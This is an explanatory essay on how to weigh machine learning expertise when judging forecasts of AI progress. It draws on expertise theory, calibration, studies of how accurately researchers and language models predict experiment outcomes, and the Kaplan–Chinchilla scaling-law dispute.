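# How to assess machine learning expertise when judging forecasts of AI progress

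## What counts as machine learning expertise, and when experience produces good judgement

Forecasts of AI progress are claims about what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. Many readers give more weight to forecasts from people who have built these systems. Nearly all the systems in dispute come from machine learning, in which a program acquires abilities by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers to fit data. A *practitioner* has personally trained machine learning systems, designed their internal structure or run experiments on them. An *outsider* judges AI progress without that experience, however distinguished they may be in another field.

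Machine learning credentials matter most when a practitioner and an outsider disagree. Suppose a practitioner who has trained large models expects AI agents to carry out month-long software projects without supervision within two years, and an outsider who has worked on the economics of automation for twenty years thinks they won't. A reader who can't check either argument in detail has to decide how much weight to give the difference in background, and that depends on what the practitioner has learned from training models.

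### What training a model involves

Most current arguments are about language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Companies seldom describe in detail how they build these models, but Hugging Face, which publishes open AI models, did so in 2025. *The Smol Training Playbook* recounts how the company's engineers made SmolLM3, a small language model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that was trained on 11 trillion tokens.

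The engineers had to choose the data (how much web text, code and mathematics), the structure of the model, and the objective, which is the quantity that training reduces. For a language model, the objective is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. They then trained the model, measured the result on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), tried to explain the scores, and repeated the process.

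Designing an architecture means deciding how to arrange the calculations inside a model. In the transformer, the design that today's leading language models share, attention heads find relevant tokens in earlier text, and the model stores intermediate results for each head. Hugging Face calculates that a 70-billion-parameter model processing about 8,000 tokens would need 20 gigabytes of memory for these results if every head had its own store. Letting four heads share one store cuts the memory to a quarter. Engineers have to test whether sharing makes the model worse, because nobody can determine that by reasoning alone.

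The test is an *ablation*, in which engineers train a small model twice, changing one thing, and compare the results. The team's standard version used a 1-billion-parameter model and took about a day and a half on eight GPUs. The engineers ran more than 100 ablations of various sizes. Together with debugging, these used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. Some results were counterintuitive. For example, adding scientific papers to the training text can make a small model worse, even though they look like ideal material.

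The main run used 384 GPUs for a month. At around 1 trillion tokens, the new model scored lower than an older model little more than half its size had at the same stage, although its loss curve looked normal. The team had already tested almost everything else, so they suspected the code that splits a model across several GPUs. They trained a smaller model with and without the splitting, saw the difference, and found that each part had been starting from the same random numbers. They fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap and restarted the run.

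Tunstall, a co-author of the playbook, says in the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered in training a large language model never reach the final paper. An outsider who reads only papers therefore doesn't see them. But much of what papers leave out is the routine engineering needed to keep a training run going. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a course at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, Foreman (2026) set aside about half an hour for starting a run and an hour for keeping it going through crashes and restarts. Recovering from a machine failure takes skill, but it's hard to see how that skill helps anyone forecast what AI will do in 2028, except perhaps by teaching them not to underestimate how long things take.

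### Five backgrounds behind one label

"AI expert" can refer to someone who has worked on large training runs at a lab. Such people are rarer than the size of the industry suggests, because the core task, pretraining, needs few people. Hugging Face says two or three people are needed to pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3. Many lab employees have never worked on pretraining.

The label also covers academics who run small experiments. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget to rent more. That year, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. On four GPUs of the kind used for SmolLM3, itself a small model, that project's ablations and debugging alone would take more than four and a half years. Academics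 do develop ideas that later work at scale, but few of them have watched a large model train, and their results arrive more slowly. In the survey behind *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), a project had a median of four contributors and lasted about five months on average.

Evaluators test finished models. They write the tasks, choose the prompts and tools, and check whether the scoring rule rewards what it should. An evaluator who runs experiments on models is a practitioner even if they have never trained one, and may know more than the trainers about how a score can mislead. People who build products on top of models learn where the models fail for customers and what it costs to prevent those failures, but this knowledge of current models helps only a little in predicting the next generation. People who write about AI range from reporters who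 work from press releases to analysts who talk to researchers every week.

Surveys rarely separate these groups. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) counted as an expert anyone who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 such people replied. That is a sensible way to find researchers, but it doesn't distinguish a person who trains frontier models from one who proves theorems about small ones. Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

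### Doing the work and talking about it

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, which is enough to contribute to the science of a field, from *interactional expertise*, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the people who do. Neither definition requires formal qualifications. One of their cases is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in northern England, whose hills were contaminated by fallout from the Chernobyl accident. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how sheep and rainwater behaved on that land, in some respects better than the government's scientists did, and Collins and Evans count this as contributory expertise. By the same reasoning, a self-taught engineer who has trained a dozen models is a practitioner, while a computer science professor who has trained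 none is an outsider on that subject.

Collins was his own example of interactional expertise. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists who were building gravitational-wave detectors, and came to talk physics with them though he was not a physicist. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reprints part of an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, about whether noise measurements on a 40-metre prototype were enough to go ahead with 4-kilometre detectors. The dispute is much the same as the one over whether small training runs predict large ones. Collins, a sociologist, could take part in it, although he had borrowed his case from a disaffected LIGO scientist.

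Collins and Evans conjecture that, in principle, a person immersed in a field's conversation can become indistinguishable from its practitioners in any test that uses only language. They call the conjecture bold and admit it is hard to test, since one would have to show that the person had learned nothing from practice. They call this kind of fluency interactional expertise, and describe it as parasitical because it decays or becomes distorted without regular contact with people who do the work. In AI it probably decays quickly. An analyst who stopped talking to researchers two years ago may still sound fluent while describing methods that the labs have dropped.

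Selinger and Mix (2004) object in *On interactional expertise* that the category puts activists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level. This criticism is strong here because it is easy to fake fluency to a reader who lacks it. A better sign of expertise than fluency is whether practitioners in a technical argument treat the person's objections as needing an answer.

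Different claims call for different kinds of expertise. Judging whether a jump in the loss will correct itself, or whether a trick that worked on a small model is likely to work on a large one, takes contributory expertise, because people seldom write down the relevant cues. Interactional expertise is often enough to judge whether a published argument hangs together, or whether a company's announcement matches the evidence offered for it. Judging a claim about how fast hospitals will adopt AI also takes contributory expertise, but in hospitals rather than machine learning. Collins and Evans say that scientists have nothing special to offer *as scientists* outside their own specialisms. They also observe that certainty about a scientific dispute tends to be greatest among scientists just outside the group doing the experiments, who know the matter through digests and conversations with colleagues.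 This is a reason to be careful with a researcher from a neighbouring field who sounds surer than the people running the models.

They do allow for *referred expertise*. The manager of a large project may not be able to do any of the jobs in it, but having done comparable work elsewhere helps the manager judge what the specialists say. Many heads of AI labs and research directors are in roughly this position.

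### When experience trains intuition

Experience doing a kind of work doesn't guarantee good judgement about it. The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman, also a psychologist, had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, starting with his own. As a young man he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but then saw statistics showing that the assessments had negligible value. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions under which intuition deserves trust.

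Experience produces good intuitive judgement only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. On this account, intuition is recognition. A nurse can sense that a newborn is falling ill because there are early signs, which the nurse has learned to recognise by seeing many sick newborns. A stock trader's hunch has no such cues behind it, because any public sign that a share was cheap would already have raised its price. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) still starts from these conditions when it sets out where expert judgement is necessary.

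Kahneman and Klein also point out that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors can be good with accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. They add that confidence is a bad guide, because people can't tell whether their own hunches come from skill. Kahneman was concerned about professionals such as intelligence analysts, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. Machine learning researchers could easily be in the same position.

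A researcher who predicts the result of tomorrow's experiment learns the answer within days, and repeats the exercise a hundred times in a single project. Most experiments are small changes to a known recipe, so there should be patterns to learn. Wrong first guesses also get corrected quickly. For example, when SmolLM3's training speed collapsed within hours of the start of its training run, Hugging Face's engineers suspected hardware. Moving the data to different storage fixed part of the problem, but sharp drops continued. The team still suspected hardware until it found that it could reproduce the drops on any single machine it chose. The cause was the software that feeds data to the model.

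Feedback in machine learning can also mislead. The team had used the faulty splitting code in its 3-billion-parameter ablations, and the results had made sense. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term *wicked* for environments where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. A bug that makes a model only somewhat worse produces a mild case, because the researcher concludes that an idea is weak when the code is broken.

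Forecasting next year's benchmark score only partly meets the conditions for experience to produce good judgement. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier survey of AI researchers, considers why anyone should think AI experts can foresee AI progress. It answers that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that performance in areas such as game playing and computer vision had improved quite regularly, and experts could use those trends. This gives researchers some regularity to learn from, but few opportunities to learn, since one who makes yearly predictions gets ten rounds of feedback in a decade, during which the methods change. Outsiders can also see a trend in published scores.

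The decade in which AI matches humans at everything is a different matter. Nobody has practised on it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, compared the task with a list of features that psychologists had linked to good and poor expert performance, and found one feature clearly in its favour: people expect and allow errors. Feedback was almost wholly missing. (Their paper is better known for reporting that experts' and non-experts' dates look alike. That result should be ignored. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, it came from misreading a spreadsheet column that recorded how people had reached their predictions, and Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.)

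Researchers' answers to this question also change with its wording, which one would not expect of a trained perception. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others for the probability that this would happen by fixed dates. The 50% point was 17 years away under the first wording and 34 under the second. When the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the combined estimate went from 2047 to 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap.

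All this applies to intuition, meaning judgement that a person cannot fully explain. When a practitioner sets out a calculation with its data and assumptions, a reader doesn't have to trust them in the same way, because someone else can check the steps. Armstrong and Sotala also note, in the experts' favour, that a forecaster can break a remote question into parts, make interim predictions and learn from those, though in their reading of the literature surprisingly many had not done this.

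### Keeping score, and four types of forecast

Practitioners who know something relevant still need a further skill to turn it into a probability. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a calibrated forecaster calls events 80% likely, about 80% of them happen. The usual overall measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all questions. A lower score is better.

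Suppose a lab plans five experiments and four succeed. Ana gives each an 80% chance. Her penalty is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 for each success and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 for the failure, so her score, the average penalty, is 0.80 / 5 = 0.16. Ben gives each a 95% chance and scores about 0.18, because his penalty for the failure is 0.90. Chloe gives 90% to the four that succeed and 30% to the one that fails, and she scores 0.026.

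Ana is perfectly calibrated here but can't tell which experiment will fail. Chloe can, and hands-on experience might plausibly provide that sort of discernment. Calibration comes from writing probabilities down and checking them afterwards, which a person can train models for years without doing. Superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) earned their name this way. Five questions are too few to prove anything about real forecasters, since Ben would beat Ana by luck whenever all five experiments worked.

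Forecasts about AI differ enough in what they demand that it pays to sort them before asking who made them.

| Type of forecast | Example | When the answer comes | Chances to learn from error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental result | Sharing memory between attention heads will not lower a test model's scores | Days to months | Many each year |
| Benchmark score | The best score on a named test at the end of next year | Months to a few years | A few each year at most |
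| Date of a broad milestone | The year machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Years or decades | Almost none |
| Effect on the world | The share of office jobs that AI has replaced by 2030 | Years, often with a dispute over causes | Few, and mostly in other fields |

It is easy to confuse a milestone with its effect. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption, since a machine may be able to do a job long before people allow it to.

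The disagreement over month-long software projects mixes several of these. One part is a benchmark forecast of how long a task the best agents will complete on some agreed test in two years. Another is whether companies will leave such agents unsupervised, which depends on liability, insurance and managers' willingness to take the risk. The practitioner and the economist might well give similar figures for the test and disagree only about the companies. In that case, the economist's twenty years of experience are much more relevant to who is right than the practitioner's experience with training runs.

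## How well researchers predict the results of experiments

If experience training models makes people better forecasters, the benefit should appear first in forecasts of experiments, where feedback is quick and frequent. Kahneman and Klein argue that people need this kind of feedback to train their intuition. A researcher proposes a change, predicts its effect, runs the experiment, compares the result with the prediction, and revises their idea of what matters.

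*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives an example of a problem that researchers work on in this way. A researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small model with the lowest average loss across the languages. A natural first experiment gives every language an equal share, but the pool holds only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so filling Zulu's share means using the same text more than four times. The researcher might suspect that this much repetition does harm, and predict that using the Zulu text only twice and giving the freed space to German will lower the average loss. A short training run shows whether the prediction is right. If the loss rises instead, the researcher has learned something about repetition, and the next prediction should be a little better.

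### Novices and experienced tuners

*Black Magic in Deep Learning* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2020) directly compared people with more and less experience. The researchers gave 31 people the same small image-recognition network and up to two hours to tune it. Participants couldn't alter the network, but they chose its hyperparameters, the settings that a person fixes before training starts, such as how many times the model sees the data and how much its numbers change at each correction. Eight participants had no experience of deep learning, twelve had less than nine months, and eleven had more. The researchers then trained the network ten times with each person's final settings and measured its accuracy on new images.

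The rank correlation between months of experience and final accuracy was 0.60, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. More experienced people also needed fewer tries to reach a given accuracy. When asked to explain their choices, novices mostly said they were guessing. Most experienced participants first left the eleven optional settings at their defaults, while novices tended to change them right away. Everyone who started from the defaults ended above 50% accuracy, whereas settings chosen at random averaged about 42%.

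This is good evidence that practice helps, but it covers only the first months of practice. The "expert" group included people with as little as nine months of experience, and it differed less from the group with some experience than from the novices. Part of the advantage may also have come from knowing to leave the defaults alone at first, which someone could explain to a novice in a minute. The experienced participants came through a university course, while the novices answered posters and emails, so the groups may have differed in other ways too, such as programming skill. Participants also saw a result after every try, so the study measured how well they improved a model with feedback, not how well they could predict results.

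### Choosing between two ideas on paper

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction without feedback. The study used pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. Each judge read summaries that left out the results, then predicted which method had won on more of the paper's benchmarks.

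For the human test, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI concerned with text, and selected 45 pairs on five topics. Five researchers judged each pair, on a topic related to their own background, and 68% of the researchers had published on their topic. They spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Wen and colleagues then used the scores to pick the most accurate researcher on each topic, and these five together got 60.0%. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search older papers got 64.4%.

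These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 45 pairs. The researchers' majority was right on 22 of them and the model on 29. The 95% interval around the human figure runs from about 34% to 63%, which is consistent with pure guessing or modest skill, but not with the 75% or 80% that many people would expect of specialists. The model's lead of seven pairs is about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two scores as separate samples (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). This suggests that the model is better but is far from proof.

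The 60.0% is not evidence of skill, because each topic had only about nine pairs. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the highest score among them would average about 69%.

The researchers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would produce. Their individual answers matched the majority's 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with the agreement between reviewers at a large AI conference. But five people tossing coins would match their own majority about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it. If years of practice had taught these researchers to recognise the same signs of a good method, they should have agreed much more often.

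The test may understate what researchers know. Wen and colleagues call the 45 pairs a challenging subset, and their model did much better on the full set of 1,585 (77%). They removed exact ties but kept pairs in which one method won narrowly, and a narrow win can be luck. More importantly, the researchers had to predict from summaries, which leave out what people learn on their own projects by working with the code, watching recent runs and looking at the model's mistakes.

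Wen and colleagues found that when the more mathematically complex method was worse, researchers often preferred it anyway. Someone judging an AI forecast can easily make the same mistake by preferring an elaborate argument to a better, simpler one.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' ratings of research ideas before and after researchers carried them out. Experts had already rated a set of proposals, some written by researchers and some by a language model. Then 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out one proposal, and reviewers rated the finished work without knowing where the idea came from. The ratings before and after were mostly weakly correlated. This is partly because reviewers disagreed with each other, which limits how strong the correlation can be.

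The average ratings are more informative. Before the experiments, experts rated the expected effectiveness of the researchers' ideas at 4.8 out of 10 and that of the AI's ideas at 6.0. Afterwards, the researchers' ideas still averaged 4.8, while the AI's had fallen to 4.1. With 43 projects, the final difference between the two groups could be chance, but the larger fall for the AI's ideas is statistically significant. So on average the experts were about right about the researchers' proposals, which were of a familiar kind, and too optimistic about the AI's, which were not. Presumably they had learned what a promising proposal by a colleague looks like, and the language model could write proposals that looked promising but weren't. All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models, so the result may not apply to work on training them.

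Experts can also disagree about which proposal is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate project from TasteVal, asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate proposals, and estimated that two researchers would prefer the same proposal out of a pair only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers had discussed their differences in pairs, counting only preferences they felt strongly about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the proposal. Nobody ran the experiments, so we can't tell who was right, but two researchers who agree barely more often than chance can't both be reliable judges of which proposal is better.

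Frequent feedback may not be enough to make experts accurate. Companies test changes to their websites by showing different versions to different visitors, so the people who run these tests regularly learn which version won. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that fifteen such practitioners, each with at least two years' experience, predicted the results of 50 real tests and were right 48.5% of the time. They were about as accurate when they were confident (49.3%), and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. The paper's explanation is that the look of a page doesn't determine how visitors will respond to it. A summary of a machine learning method may likewise not determine how well the method works, in which case no amount of practice would help someone who has only the summary.

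### Experts with a budget of experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn let their experts run experiments. They were measuring experimental research taste, their term for skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them once someone else has chosen the problem. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts worked on each of the eight tasks, which included choosing training data and making models resist harmful requests.

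Every attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a data-centre GPU. The experts described their experiments in words, and Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The AI systems that Jaffe and Sherburn were testing worked under the same rules and used the same coding model, so differences in programming skill did not decide the outcome. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

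Jaffe and Sherburn express the result as a *compute multiplier*, which is the amount of computing the best expert attempt needed to reach a given score, divided by the amount the model needed. Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so they are compared at the weaker one's final score. If the model passed the expert's final score after 20 hours, and the expert used the full 40 hours, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If instead the model finishes lower, with a score that the expert passed after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the multipliers across runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a 2 on one task and a 0.5 on another average to 1. Direct comparison works poorly for models far above or below the experts, so they compare the newest models with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and convert the result into human terms.

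The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half as much computing as the best expert attempt. Its advantage in final score was smaller, at 1.14 times the experts' improvement over a weak starting solution. GPT-5.2, which was new in December 2025, had a multiplier of only 0.28. After such a fast rise, people with credentials in this kind of work now have to compete with cheap advice from models.

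The interval is wide because results differ enormously from task to task. The baseline is the best human attempt on each task, so a typical expert did worse than the baseline. However, the tasks had fast, clear scoring, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by about half. That could be chance, since there were only four tasks, and no humans attempted this version.

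TasteVal included no novices, so it can't show how much experience helped the experts. Results varied widely among people with impressive careers, so someone choosing an adviser by their former employer would have had a fair chance of picking a weak one.

### Run-to-run noise

In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best experts used their first experiment to measure how much their results varied by chance. Training a model involves random choices, such as the initial values of its internal numbers and the order of the data. A number called the seed determines these choices, so the same recipe gives slightly different scores with different seeds. The experts later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

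Suppose repeated runs of one recipe have a standard deviation of 0.4 points on some test, and a change appears to raise the score by 0.5 points. With one run of each version, the standard error of the difference is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57, so the gain is less than one standard error. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to about 0.25, so the same average gain is about two standard errors.

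| Runs of each version | Standard error of the difference | Gain of 0.5 in standard errors | Chance that a useless change appears to gain at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2.8 | 0.3% |

A researcher who tries twenty useless changes, once each, should therefore expect about four of them to seem worth half a point. If the researcher believes those results, they learn four false lessons and become more confident. This is how somebody can run hundreds of experiments and still have poor intuitions. The problem is worse for large training runs, because a team that has spent a month training on hundreds of GPUs can seldom repeat the run with another seed.

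The experts also usually changed one thing at a time, while Fable 5.1 put several training runs into a single experiment and rarely abandoned an idea halfway. The best human attempts averaged about 49 proposed experiments, compared with about 24 for Opus 5.5. Small, separate experiments make it easier to see which change caused a result, although Opus 5.5 evidently did well with fewer.

Noise limits how accurate any prediction can be. In a further test, Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main study, given the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt. They measured error in units of the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the next score would equal the last gave an average error of 0.61. At least a third of that error was unavoidable. They ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each and found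 that even a predictor who knew the true average result would be off by at least 0.21. The best models' error was about halfway between the two figures. No humans made predictions in this test, although it is much closer to a researcher's daily work than choosing between two summaries.

### Predicting the direction and the size of an effect

Predicting whether a change will help is easier than predicting how much it will help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 288 changes to working solutions to eight machine learning problems from past public competitions. Half of the changes were meant to raise the score, and half to lower it while still looking reasonable. Other copies of the models then predicted the new score from the code and the proposed change.

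Opus 5.5, the most accurate, got the direction right for 82% of the changes. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variance in the results (an R² of 0.49). Its accuracy varied widely between problems, with an R² of 0.94 on one that involved classifying abusive comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds from photographs. In one dog-breed experiment, a model had proposed a stronger penalty on large internal values and predicted that it would lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a large drop, but the score rose substantially.

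Bansal and colleagues report that all the models underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. Even a good forecaster should underestimate large effects. Someone who can't tell which of ten promising ideas will be the big success should predict a moderate gain for all ten, which will be too low for the one that succeeds. If predictions explain half the variance and are right on average, the predicted change should be about half the actual one for large effects. For Opus 5.5 the fraction was 0.61, so its predictions were slightly too extreme. When it predicted a change of a given size, the actual change averaged about four-fifths of that.

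Likewise, a researcher who underestimated how large one famous advance would be may still have made the best prediction available at the time. An assessor can tell only by looking at all their predictions, including the dull ones.

Bansal and colleagues did not test humans. They also ran each change only once, so some of what the models failed to predict was noise. The problems they used were much smaller than training a language model.

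A researcher who is unsure whether an idea will work can test it in a small experiment first. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, measured how much this helps an automated research agent choose between fifteen possible next steps. Choosing at random gave an average final score of 0.684, where 1 equals the best published result. When a language model chose by reading the proposals and code, the score was 0.711. When it could also run small pilot experiments before choosing, the score was 0.729. Trying every option in full and keeping the best gave 0.748, without counting the extra computing time. Reading alone therefore achieved about 40% of the possible improvement over random choice, and adding pilots raised that to about 70%. If human researchers are similar, some of a practitioner's advantage comes from being able to run pilots, and they lose that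 part when asked for an opinion on the spot.

### What a record of past experiments adds

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closest to a controlled test of experience in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, though their subjects were again language models. They assembled records of 2,653 real experiments on training language models and running them efficiently, which together had used nearly 172,000 hours of H100 time. To isolate the effect of experience, they had the same model predict the same new experiments twice, once with no records and once after reading the results of earlier experiments in the same setting.

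Across five settings, the records raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.51 to 0.77. When the model had to pick three experiments out of sixteen, the records also cut the average loss from missing the best one by 58%.

In one of these settings, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with thirteen models. The weakest result with records (0.64) was slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). Without records, raising one model's reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest only increased its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records at the lowest level increased it to 0.89. If people are at all like these models, an ordinary researcher who has seen a few hundred results from a project will usually predict its next experiment better than a clever outsider who thinks hard about it.

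The comparison with people is limited because a language model can read hundreds of complete records at once, whereas a person remembers only some of them, and perhaps remembers the successes better than the failures. The models also benefited from reading about experiments they had not run, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing the results. If so, an outsider could gain some of that knowledge by reading a laboratory's records, and a practitioner who has moved to a different kind of model may have less relevant knowledge than their CV implies.

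Records from other settings helped less. In a separate test on five settings, all of which involved training small language models, adding records from the other four settings raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. The added records improved the ranking in every setting but made the predicted sizes slightly less accurate in one.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simple statistical method that predicts a new experiment will turn out like the most similar past ones. It usually beat the language model without records within a single setting, but did much worse across settings, with an average correlation of 0.36 against the model's 0.63. One failure involved Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's numbers during training. Changes involving Muon had mostly helped in other settings, so the method predicted that a new one would improve the score, a measure of how well the model predicts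 text, by 0.018. But this setting already used Muon, and the change made the score worse by 0.036. The language model without records had predicted that it would worsen by 0.035. A researcher who moves to a new laboratory can make the same mistake as the statistical method by expecting the old laboratory's tricks to work there.

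## Extrapolating from training runs and from public trends

A lab's records help it predict the results of its next small experiment. It can usually afford a large training run only once, so it has to predict the result beforehand, extrapolating much further from its past results. Labs do this with a *scaling law*, a formula fitted to small runs that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. People who have never trained a model also extrapolate, but from published scores.

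### From small runs to a large one

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to spend a fixed budget of computation. A bigger model needs more computation for every token, so on a fixed budget it reads less text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and recorded the final losses. Then they searched for the constants that made this formula fit those losses best:

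L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can always guess the next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

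Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a lab can try many pairs of N and D that cost the same and pick the pair with the lowest predicted loss. DeepMind had already trained a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

1.69 + 406.4/(280 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7/(300 × 10⁹)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99.

Most of the avoidable loss comes from the data term. A model a quarter of the size, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, costs about the same and should do better:

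1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A fall from 1.99 to 1.94 therefore means that this probability rises from about 13.6% to 14.4% on a typical token. The change is small, but when Hoffmann and colleagues trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. In one of their three methods, the prediction was based on runs that had used at most about 1/190 of Gopher's computation.

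### Why two labs gave different advice

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had done a similar study and reached a different answer. For a tenfold increase in computation, they advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2. The best model size grew as computation to the power 0.73 according to Kaplan and 0.50 according to Hoffmann. If computation increased a thousandfold, the model would be 155 times larger under Kaplan's rule and 32 times larger under Hoffmann's. Several labs followed Kaplan's advice and trained ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens each.

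Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how much a model's numbers change at each correction, and engineers usually raise it gradually at the start of a run (the warm-up) and lower it towards the end (the decay). Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the rate had come down.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's result with small models, then corrected the procedure one step at a time. The table gives the exponent for model size on one of their two datasets.

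| Procedure | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.84 |
| Also count the cost of the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the decay to the length of the run | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, and tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.50 |

The learning-rate warm-up mattered more than the decay. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the decay, but it made little difference. Kaplan's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size, and a very small model should have finished training by then. Small models therefore appeared to need more data than they did, which made the need for data seem to grow more slowly with model size than it does.

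In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song traced much of the gap to Kaplan's team leaving embeddings out of their parameter counts. Embeddings are the tables that turn tokens into numbers, and they make up a large share of a small model's parameters but almost none of a large one's. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan had used, left the embeddings out of the count, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They did most of this with algebra and checked it by training models with fewer than 5 million parameters.

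So Hoffmann and colleagues were right about the answer, which they had tested by training Chinchilla, but their explanation of why Kaplan's answer differed was a guess, and mostly wrong. A practitioner's explanation of why something worked deserves less trust than the result itself, unless somebody has tested the explanation separately.

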